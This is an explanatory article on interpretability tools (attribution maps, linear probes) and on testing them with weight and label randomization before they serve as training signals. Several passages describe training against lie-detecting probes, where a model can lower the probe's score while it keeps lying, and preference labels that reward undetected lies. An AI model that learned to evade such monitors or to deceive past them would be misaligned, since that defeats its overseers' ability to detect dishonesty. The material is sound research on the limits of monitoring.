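# Testing interpretability tools before using them as training signals

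## How an interpretability tool becomes a training signal

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, including which parts of an input an answer depends on and what information the inner layers carry. Researchers built most of its tools for people to run on finished models and study the output, perhaps finding a fault. Because the output is a number or a grid of numbers, a training process can also try to raise or lower it, which makes it a training signal. Some developers therefore use the tools during training, for example by penalizing a language model whenever a lie detector flags its internal state. However, a tool that is useful for studying a finished model may work badly as a training signal.

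### Weights, activations and logits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training computes a loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are bad, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts at the output and works backwards layer by layer.

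Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input. They change with each input, whereas the weights change only during training. Many networks pass their activations through a function called ReLU, defined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. The function is flat for negative values, so its derivative there is zero and no gradient passes back through it.

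At the end, the network produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. These answers are the classes in an image classifier and the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Work on explaining a decision usually starts from the logit because, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out, the probability of "dog" also goes up when the scores for other classes go down, even if the logit for "dog" stays the same.

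### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of an input (each pixel or token) to show how much it mattered to the model's output. Attribution maps for images are also called saliency maps. In the formulas below, $x$ is the input, $x_i$ is one pixel value, and $S_c(x)$ is the logit for class $c$.

The simplest map is the input gradient:

$$\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For each pixel $i$, a saliency map measures how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight is that pixel's importance. Simonyan and colleagues extended this reasoning to deep networks by treating the network as if it were linear near a given image. One backward pass computes the whole map.

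Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying a pixel's value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that this is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the gradient stays constant as the pixel goes to zero. A pixel that is already zero gets an attribution of zero whatever the model's weights are.

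Both maps fail where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network of one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, so the input clearly mattered. Yet the function stops rising at $x = 1$, and at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and collects the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

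$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A pixel's attribution is the average slope along the path times the change in the pixel's value. In the one-ReLU network, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions of all pixels always add up to this change, $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$.

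Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops short of the pixels. Image models often consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter yields a feature map, a coarse grid of activations that still follows the layout of the image. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer and $Z$ the number of cells in it. The method computes

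$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how strongly it raises the class score on average, adds the maps up, and keeps only the positive part. The result is blurry, with only 14 by 14 cells for the classifiers VGG and AlexNet, and has to be stretched to the size of the picture. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for the cat class covered the cat and left out the dog.

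Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Suppose a ReLU received the value $z$ on the way forward, and the signal $g$ reaches it from the layer above on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes $g$ on if $z$ was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition:

$$g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g > 0]$$

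Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the method computes a gradient but sets every negative signal to zero at each ReLU. With $z = 2$ and $g = -3$, ordinary backpropagation passes on −3 and the guided version passes on 0. This was meant to exclude neurons that lower the score, and it did produce sharper images. But the images are not true gradients, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves pointed out, and they are largely a redrawing of the input.

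*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) groups most of these methods into one family. Each replaces the network with a linear approximation, and they differ in how they compute the approximation and at which layer.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's internal activations. The common kind is linear:

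$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

The vector $h$ holds the activations at some layer, $w$ is a vector of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. In a language model $h$ usually comes from the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Whoever fits the probe collects labelled examples, records the activations and adjusts only $w$ and $b$. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage and deception, does this with the logistic loss

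$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of transcript $i$ and $y_i$ is +1 if it contains a falsehood and −1 if not. The loss is small when falsehoods get high scores and everything else gets low ones. The function $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ converts a score into a probability.

Linear probes were first used only for measurement. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a probe at each of many layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to see how easily a linear rule could recover the correct class. The probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block they measured. They compared the probes to thermometers and blocked gradients from passing from the probes into the network, so that measuring the model could not change it. Using a probe in a training loss requires letting those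 gradients through.

### The routes into training

The most direct route is a loss term with gradients passing through the tool. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, on toxic online comments and added a toxicity probe's output to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

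The first term is the ordinary penalty for predicting the text badly, and $\lambda$, set to 1, controls how much the probe counts. The probe was frozen, so its weights stayed fixed while the model's changed. Since the derivative of $w \cdot h + b$ with respect to $h$ is $w$, every training step uses the exact direction in which to shift the activations to lower the score.

An attribution map can also be part of the loss. A developer might penalize the scores the map assigns to the background of a photograph, hoping the classifier will learn to rely on the object. Computing most maps already involves a derivative, so training has to differentiate a second time, with respect to the weights. The idea is about as old as the maps themselves. Simonyan and colleagues ended their paper with a plan to incorporate saliency maps into learning.

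A tool can also supply a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, an outside process grades it, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. The algorithm doesn't depend on how the grade was produced, so no gradient has to pass through the tool. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce hallucination, the confident statement of false facts. One set of probes flags claims that look false. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and another set of probes grades the retraction or correction. That grade becomes part of the reward.

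During training, the reward probes read the activations of the base model, a copy from before training, as it processes the new text. The probes never receive the activations of the model in training, so that model can raise its reward only by writing something different.

Much of this route's appeal is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that their probes are about 90 times cheaper per graded correction than the source of their ground-truth labels, and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports fitting a reward probe on 500 responses for under three dollars. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used an earlier version of the idea in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They placed the probe inside the reward model, the separate network that grades answers when developers train on human preferences, and used it to subtract reward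 for signs of flattering agreement with the user.

Further from the model's weights, a tool can label the training data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, started from about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. They fitted a lie-detecting probe on 5% of them and used it to help decide which answer counts as "preferred" in the rest. A truthful answer is worth 1 point, a lie that the probe catches −1, and a lie that slips past it 2, on the assumption that a hurried human labeller likes an undetected lie best. The chance that the truthful answer wins is

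$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}$$

with $R_t$ and $R_d$ the points for the truthful and the deceptive answer. An undetected lie therefore beats the truth about 73% of the time. A detected one wins about 12% of the time by the same formula, though the paper gives 5%. The probe then drops out, and the policy learns from the labels alone or from a reward model fitted to them.

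Wehner and Fritz also tried a simpler form of labelling. They sampled five replies to each prompt, labelled the one with the lowest toxicity score as chosen and the one with the highest as rejected, and trained the model to prefer the chosen reply.

A developer can combine any of these routes with periodic refitting, which means retraining the probe on the current model's activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) combines refitting with a loss term. After every update to the model, the probe takes several fitting steps from its current weights; a variant fits a new probe from scratch each time. The drawback of refitting is that the target changes during training. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which rewards language models based on their attention activity, keeps its critic frozen so that the reward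 function stays the same throughout.

### Why reading and training make different demands

Someone who reads a probe's scores needs them to be accurate on the current model, but it doesn't matter much why they are accurate. If lies and some harmless by-product of lying always occur together in this model, a probe that responds only to the by-product still detects lies well.

Training can lower a probe's score without stopping the lies it was built to detect, as a small invented example shows. Let a layer have two activations, $h = (3, 1)$, and let the probe have $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. Its score is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which clearly signals a lie. Suppose that later layers produce the lie when a different combination, $h_1 + 2h_2$, is large, and that here it equals 5. In the original model, both quantities are high on lies and low on honest answers, so the probe passes every accuracy test.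 If training then pushes the score down to zero by the smallest possible change in the activations, they move to (1.4, 1.8), where the probe gives 2.8 − 1.8 − 1 = 0. But 1.4 + 2 × 1.8 is still 5, so the model still lies and the probe no longer detects it.

Training needs the tool's output to change when the targeted behaviour changes, and not otherwise, and this must stay true as the weights move. A frozen probe doesn't guarantee that. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes a failure in which the model's representations drift and the score falls while the behaviour persists. Refitting the probe only partly addresses drift. In that study, refitting reuses the original labelled texts, so the probe tracks how the current model represents old examples of harm or dishonesty, which may not resemble what the model has since learned to write.

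With the labelling route, the model cannot alter a label once it is assigned, but the tool's mistakes can still do damage. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best possible policy under their scheme is still deceptive if the detector misses the lie and the labeller likes it. Someone reading the detector's results can tolerate one missed lie in ten, but when the same detector's labels are used for training, they in effect show the model which lies are rewarded.

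Attribution maps are hard to check even when they are only used to read a model, because nobody has an independent record of which pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that when a map looks odd, it is difficult to tell whether the model or the method is at fault. A sensible-looking map is weak evidence that the method works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several popular maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model, and found some of them strikingly similar. A person misled by such a map draws a wrong conclusion about one model, whereas a loss term built on it would keep changing weights throughout training, with no assurance that those weights produced the decision.

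Training on an interpretability tool may also make it useless for reading the model afterwards, which is why some critics, as Wehner and Fritz note, call the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". Experiments can partly settle whether and when this happens. But some tools are unsuitable as training signals from the start, and a developer can find that out before training begins.

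## Randomizing the weights and the labels

Researchers can test whether an attribution map depends on the model by deliberately damaging the model and computing the map again. Adebayo and colleagues developed two tests from this idea in 2018. The weight randomization test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The label randomization test compares the trained network with one trained on the same images with shuffled labels. Both borrow from statistics, where researchers compare a real experiment with one in which randomization has broken the link under study.

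Every attribution method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its map the same. An invariance rules the method out for a task that depends on what changed; otherwise it is harmless. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from CT scans. If someone assigns the diagnoses to the scans at random, retrains the model and gets the same map, then the original map didn't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis, however plausible it looked.

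Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls both checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for its intended use.

The weight test matters even more for a training signal than for a tool that people only read, because training changes a model only through its weights. If a map stays the same when the weights change, a loss term computed from the map also stays the same, and its gradient gives no direction for updating the weights.

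Some methods do meet this requirement. In a linear model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. With weights of 3 and −1, the gradient is (3, −1). Replacing the weights with 0.2 and 0.5 changes it to (0.2, 0.5).

### Replacing the weights from the top down

In an image classifier, the layers nearest the image mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the top layers combine the results into a score, or logit, for each class. Adebayo and colleagues computed the map for the trained network, replaced the weights of the layer that produces the logits with random ones, and computed the map again for the same image. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights were left, a procedure they call cascading randomization. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation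 0.01, with the extreme values cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

The first step turns the class scores into arbitrary mixtures of the features below, so a map that explains the decision should change at once. The later steps show how far down the randomization must go before a less sensitive method's map changes.

A cascade cannot separate the effect of one layer from the effects of the layers above it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized each layer separately, leaving all the others at their trained values.

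Their main results on photographs come from Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category is among its top five predictions 93.9% of the time. They divided the network into 17 blocks, from the logits down to the first convolution, and randomized every trainable parameter in each block, including the biases and the variables of batch normalization, a step that rescales activations.

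The tests also covered two small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. A convolutional network with two convolutional layers reached 99.2% accuracy on the digits, and a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without convolutions, reached 98.7%.

The main comparison covered eight kinds of map. Five were the input gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. A sixth, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the Grad-CAM map, stretched to the size of the picture, by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The remaining two applied SmoothGrad to the gradient and to integrated gradients. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages them:

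$$E_{\text{sg}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i)$$

Here $E$ is the underlying method and each $g_i$ is a fresh sample of noise.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Whether a map counts as changed depends on the similarity measure, and much of the later disagreement about these tests is due to the choice of measure. Adebayo and colleagues used four.

Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between pixel $i$'s rank in one map and its rank in the other, it is

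$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the orders agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier workshop paper on the weight test, uses this measure because a map is useful mainly for ranking the parts of an input.

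The later paper computed this correlation twice, once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values. A positive score marks a pixel that raised the class score, and a negative one marks a pixel that lowered it. Taking absolute values treats both as important. The two correlations can differ widely. For example, suppose two maps of four pixels have scores (4, 3, 2, 1) and (4, −3, −2, 1). Their absolute values are identical, so the absolute correlation is 1. The signed ranks are 4, 3, 2, 1 in the first map and 4, 1, 2, 3 in the second, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the signed correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

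The structural similarity index, or SSIM, comes from the study of image quality. It slides a small window over both maps, here five pixels wide, and compares what is inside:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance within the window, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance between the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps.

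HOG similarity compares the outlines in two maps. A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) divides a map into cells, here of 16 by 16 pixels, and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. (These gradients run across the picture and are unrelated to the ones that backpropagation computes.) The similarity of two maps is the ordinary correlation between their histograms. If both maps outline the same bird, HOG similarity is high even when the scores along the outline differ.

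A similarity of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated maps score. Adebayo and colleagues compared real attribution maps for 50 ImageNet images with maps of pure random noise, and all four similarity measures were within 0.005 of zero. This baseline is easy to exceed, though. Two maps of the same photograph may be similar because they share the photograph, and a comparison with noise doesn't show how much of the similarity is due to that.

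Cosine similarity can also be misleading. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the weight test to an image model that produces an attribution map as part of its computation. After full randomization, the new map's rank correlation with the original was negative, and the overlap between the two maps' top tenths was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Their cosine similarity was still 0.963. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers, which is always small when all the numbers are positive and similar in size. For example, the lists (1, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1) rank their entries in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

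### Results of the weight test

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed in 2018. Their maps changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3 from the top layer down, and the rank correlations between the original and new maps fell. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps didn't change. In the published paper, Adebayo and colleagues report that this was true on every network and data set, no matter how much of the network they randomized, and that both maps stayed almost the same no matter which single layer they randomized.

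In one medical example, an Inception v4 network was trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the same X-ray before and after every weight was randomized, even though the randomization erased what the network had learned in training.

Adebayo and colleagues later corrected the claim of complete invariance, which was too strong, on the page where they publish their code. Guided backpropagation is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts its map. Even then, the map from a fully random network looks very much like the input image. The correction doesn't change the verdict, because the method is still insensitive to the layers that turn features into a decision. This insensitivity arises because the method discards negative signals at every ReLU.

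The evidence that Guided Grad-CAM fails is weaker. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' draft noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. They should differ, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, which should blank out every area where Grad-CAM is zero. The published paper still reports the same result for both methods, so it is safer not to count Guided Grad-CAM's failure as independent evidence.

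The four measures also disagreed about Grad-CAM. Its SSIM stayed high throughout the cascade, close to that of the two methods that failed, so its pass depends on the rank correlations and on how the maps look. The SSIM formula may explain the high score. In a window where both maps are nearly flat and close to zero, the formula's small constants dominate and the score approaches 1. A blurry map with large empty areas has many such windows.

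Suppose a developer used a guided backpropagation map in a loss, for example to penalize scores on the background of a photograph. The map hardly depends on the upper layers, so the penalty would give them almost no gradient, and they could keep using the background. The penalty would mainly change the early filters, which do affect the map. The loss might well go down, but that would not be evidence that the classifier had stopped relying on the background.

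These rankings describe particular networks in 2018, and newer runs only partly confirm them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the weight test on two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It re-initialized the convolutional and linear layers but left the normalization layers and a few other parameters as trained. The table gives the similarity between each method's maps before and after randomization, averaged over 565 images. Each entry shows the absolute rank correlation before the slash and the HOG similarity after it.

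| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.86 | constant map | 0.25 / 0.86 |

The gradient and Grad-CAM again came closest to zero overall. Unlike the other methods, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar colour, hides some of them, and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Its HOG similarity of 0.86 comes from the patches, whose borders follow the edges in the photograph whatever the network's weights are. On ResNet-50, the randomized network's output no longer depended on the patches, so LIME returned a constant map, and the similarity is zero only by convention.

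That run left out guided backpropagation, but *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested deconvolution, a similar method that also discards negative signals during the backward pass. After the last three layers of VGG-16 had been replaced with random ones, deconvolution kept a signed rank correlation of 0.999 and a HOG similarity of 0.985, while integrated gradients fell to a rank correlation of 0.10 and a HOG similarity of 0.30. SSIM alone would have made deconvolution look more sensitive than integrated gradients, with scores of 0.48 and 0.58 respectively. The input gradient did worse than in the other runs, with a rank correlation of 0.42, though here most of the network still had its trained weights.

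There are also objections to the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its outcome depends on the task the model was trained for. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that randomizing from the top changes some of the network's activations only slightly.

### The disagreement over integrated gradients

Integrated gradients and gradient times input fit neither group. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of Inception v3, a person could still see the bird in either method's map of a junco, a small songbird. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity reflected this resemblance to the original map. But the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still showed the bird's shape but no longer showed which pixels counted for the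 class and which counted against it.

The workshop paper used rank correlation on absolute values and concluded more broadly that random and trained networks give similar explanations. In a short reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the measurement. Both had helped invent integrated gradients, so they were not neutral, but anyone can check their argument.

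The trouble starts with the black pixels. Because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between a pixel and the baseline, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the weights are. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two networks produce maps that agree on those pixels. Once the signs are gone, the zeros all share the lowest rank in both maps, which pushes the rank correlation up. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining pixels are in unrelated order, the absolute rank correlation comes to about

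$$\rho \approx \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

For $p = 0.5$ this is 0.86, and for $p = 0.8$ it is 0.98. Two maps that share only the black background therefore look almost identical by this measure. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern in a simulation, where the correlation passed 0.8 once half the entries were zero.

They then measured the maps of a small MNIST network again, averaging over 50 images. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the original and randomized networks' maps fell to 0.0. When they took absolute values and counted only nonzero pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, then levelled off near 0.4. It stayed there because a map from random weights is roughly the image multiplied by random numbers, and two such products had an average correlation of 0.424.

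Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs, which have far fewer black pixels. They multiplied one image $x$ by two unrelated random vectors $u$ and $v$, which stood in for the gradients of two different networks. The image dominated both products. At each pixel, the absolute values $|x_i u_i|$ and $|x_i v_i|$ share the factor $|x_i|$, so bright pixels tend to score high in both maps. The signed products are uncorrelated on average, because $u_i$ and $v_i$ are as likely to differ in sign as to agree.

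Both sides can therefore be right. Integrated gradients does respond to the weights, but mostly in the signs and total of its attributions, which many displays omit. Sundararajan and Taly saw the total shrink towards zero, along with the class score, as they randomized the network. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled the maps to run from −1 to 1 before comparing them, which hides the total.

A loss term can discard the same information. If a developer penalizes the absolute or squared scores of integrated gradients, part of the penalty's pattern comes from the brightness of the pixels, which the optimizer cannot change. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so penalizing the scores of a photograph's black background has no effect, even if the classifier uses the darkness of the background as a clue. Changing the baseline to grey, for example, would move this problem to grey pixels.

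### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights differs from a trained one in almost every respect. It has no useful filters, and its scores are arbitrary. A map might therefore change simply because only one of the networks was trained. The label randomization test removes this difference by comparing two trained networks.

Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled 2. They then trained a network on the shuffled set until it predicted the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. No rule connects these images to their labels, so the network can only memorize the pairs, and it does no better than guessing on new images. Finally, they compared this network's maps with those of a network of the same architecture trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

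The gradient and its SmoothGrad version changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation changed visibly, but its map from the memorizing network still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone who saw only that map could easily take it for a sensible explanation.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input behaved as they had in the weight test. Many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. The effect was strongest on MNIST, with its black background, but it also appeared on Fashion-MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps, produced from a network that memorized its labels, for legitimate ones.

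The label test can expose a tool that passes the weight test. For example, a tool might highlight whatever makes an image of a handwritten 7 easy to recognize again, such as an unusual stroke. Random weights would change its output, because a random network has memorized nothing. But the tool might give similar maps for networks trained on true and shuffled labels, since it responds to what the network has memorized about the image rather than to the features that make it a 7. Used as a training signal, the tool would give both networks about the same loss, so it could not favour one that had learned the real connection between images and labels over one that had memorized shuffled labels.

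An unchanged map is somewhat weaker evidence in the label test than in the weight test because, as one reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues pointed out, the features that help a network memorize an image may also help it classify the image. The label test also takes more computation. Randomizing weights takes moments, even on a large model, while shuffling labels requires training a second model from scratch. Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on their small networks, not on Inception v3.

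### Why an untrained filter can produce a convincing map

An edge detector marks the places where brightness changes abruptly. It uses neither a model nor labels, so randomizing either one leaves its output unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues compared several Inception v3 maps with edge-detector images, and the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled those images most. The edges of a bird are usually part of the bird, so a person who expects the classifier to use the bird will think a map of those edges confirms it. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

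To find out where the edges come from, they worked through two very simple models. The first is a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ at every point, so with random weights the gradient map is white noise and plainly passes the weight test. For integrated gradients, the slope along the path from the baseline $x'$ to the input is always $w$, which gives

$$(x - x') \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - x') \odot w$$

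where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The published paper has an extra factor of ½ in this result, because a stray $\alpha$ slipped into the integral. The version without it must be right, since the attributions have to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and with the ½ they would add up to only half of that. The error doesn't affect the conclusion. With a black baseline and random weights, the map is the image multiplied by noise, so it looks like a noisy copy of the image.

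The second model has a single convolutional layer. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU to each result, and adds everything up. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. Away from the border, the gradient for pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

In this formula, the gradient depends only on the filter and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are active. The pixel's brightness doesn't appear in it. In an evenly coloured area the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so every pixel gets the same score. The score changes at an edge because the pattern of active ReLUs changes there.

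A single row of pixels can show this. Suppose the filter adds a pixel's brightness to that of its left neighbour and subtracts that of its right neighbour, and the row has dark pixels with brightness 1 followed by bright pixels with brightness 5. Away from the edge, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in the dark part and 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 in the bright part, so those ReLUs are active. The only inactive ReLU is at the last dark pixel, where the result is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. The gradient is then 0 for the last two dark pixels, 2 for the first bright one, and 1 throughout the flat areas on both sides. The map marks only the edge, although the filter is untrained.

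Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that something similar may happen in deeper networks. A reviewer also questioned how much the example shows, because a single convolution followed by pooling is a kind of edge detector, so a map full of edges may describe it faithfully. That is a fair objection to calling the map wrong, but the map still isn't evidence of learning, since untrained filters produce the same kind of picture.

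A map that stays much the same after randomization can still carry some information about the architecture. Convolutional networks pick up structure in images even with random weights. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites a result from Alain and Bengio in which features from a random convolutional network gave a test error of only 2% on MNIST. A map that reflects this built-in structure may be useful for studying architectures. During ordinary training, however, the architecture and the images stay fixed, so the part of the map that comes from them alone only adds a constant to the loss.

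Comparing a map directly with the input helps show how much of the map comes from the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies a weather model that represents the Earth as a graph, adds this comparison to the weight test. It compares the trained model's map with the maps of five randomized copies, then compares both kinds of map with the input. If a map resembles the input about equally well before and after randomization, the resemblance probably comes from the input. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both did well on this model, so their tendency to redraw photographs and digits doesn't extend to every kind of data.

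## Why guided backpropagation redraws the input

Guided backpropagation draws a recognizable picture even when every weight in the network is random. It builds its map by passing a signal back through those weights, so one would expect random speckle. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why this doesn't happen in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. The method discards negative signals, which stops the random weights from cancelling one another. Adding up many random filters then gives roughly the input image, and roughly the same image for every class.

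### Three rules for the backward pass

Guided backpropagation combines the plain input gradient with an older method called DeconvNet. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image had set off a particular activation. It runs the network in reverse, layer by layer, back to the pixels. Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which divide a feature map into small windows and keep only the largest value in each. To reverse this step, DeconvNet needs "switches", which record where each maximum was. DeconvNet also applies a ReLU to the signal at each layer on the way back. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that the network's feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so the reconstructed ones shouldn't be either.

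Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that DeconvNet does almost the same thing as computing a gradient. Both methods treat convolutions and max-pooling the same way and differ only at the ReLUs, so one line is enough to describe each. As before, $z$ is the value a ReLU receives in the forward pass, and $g$ is the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass.

| Method | Signal passed on | $z=2,\ g=3$ | $z=2,\ g=-3$ | $z=-1,\ g=3$ |
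|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0]$ | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | $g \cdot \mathbf{1}[g>0]$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | $g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g>0]$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The condition on $z$ is a mask from the forward pass that lets a signal through only where the ReLU was active. Nie and colleagues call the condition on $g$ the backward ReLU, because $g \cdot \mathbf{1}[g>0]$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(g)$. The plain gradient uses only the mask, and DeconvNet uses only the backward ReLU. Guided backpropagation uses both, and it needs both to redraw the image.

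### Adding up random filters

The theorem is about a small network with an input image, one convolutional layer followed by a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. The convolutional layer has $N$ filters with $p$ weights each. As the filters slide across the image, they cover the patches $y_1, \dots, y_J$, each a list of $p$ pixel values. The logit for class $k$ is

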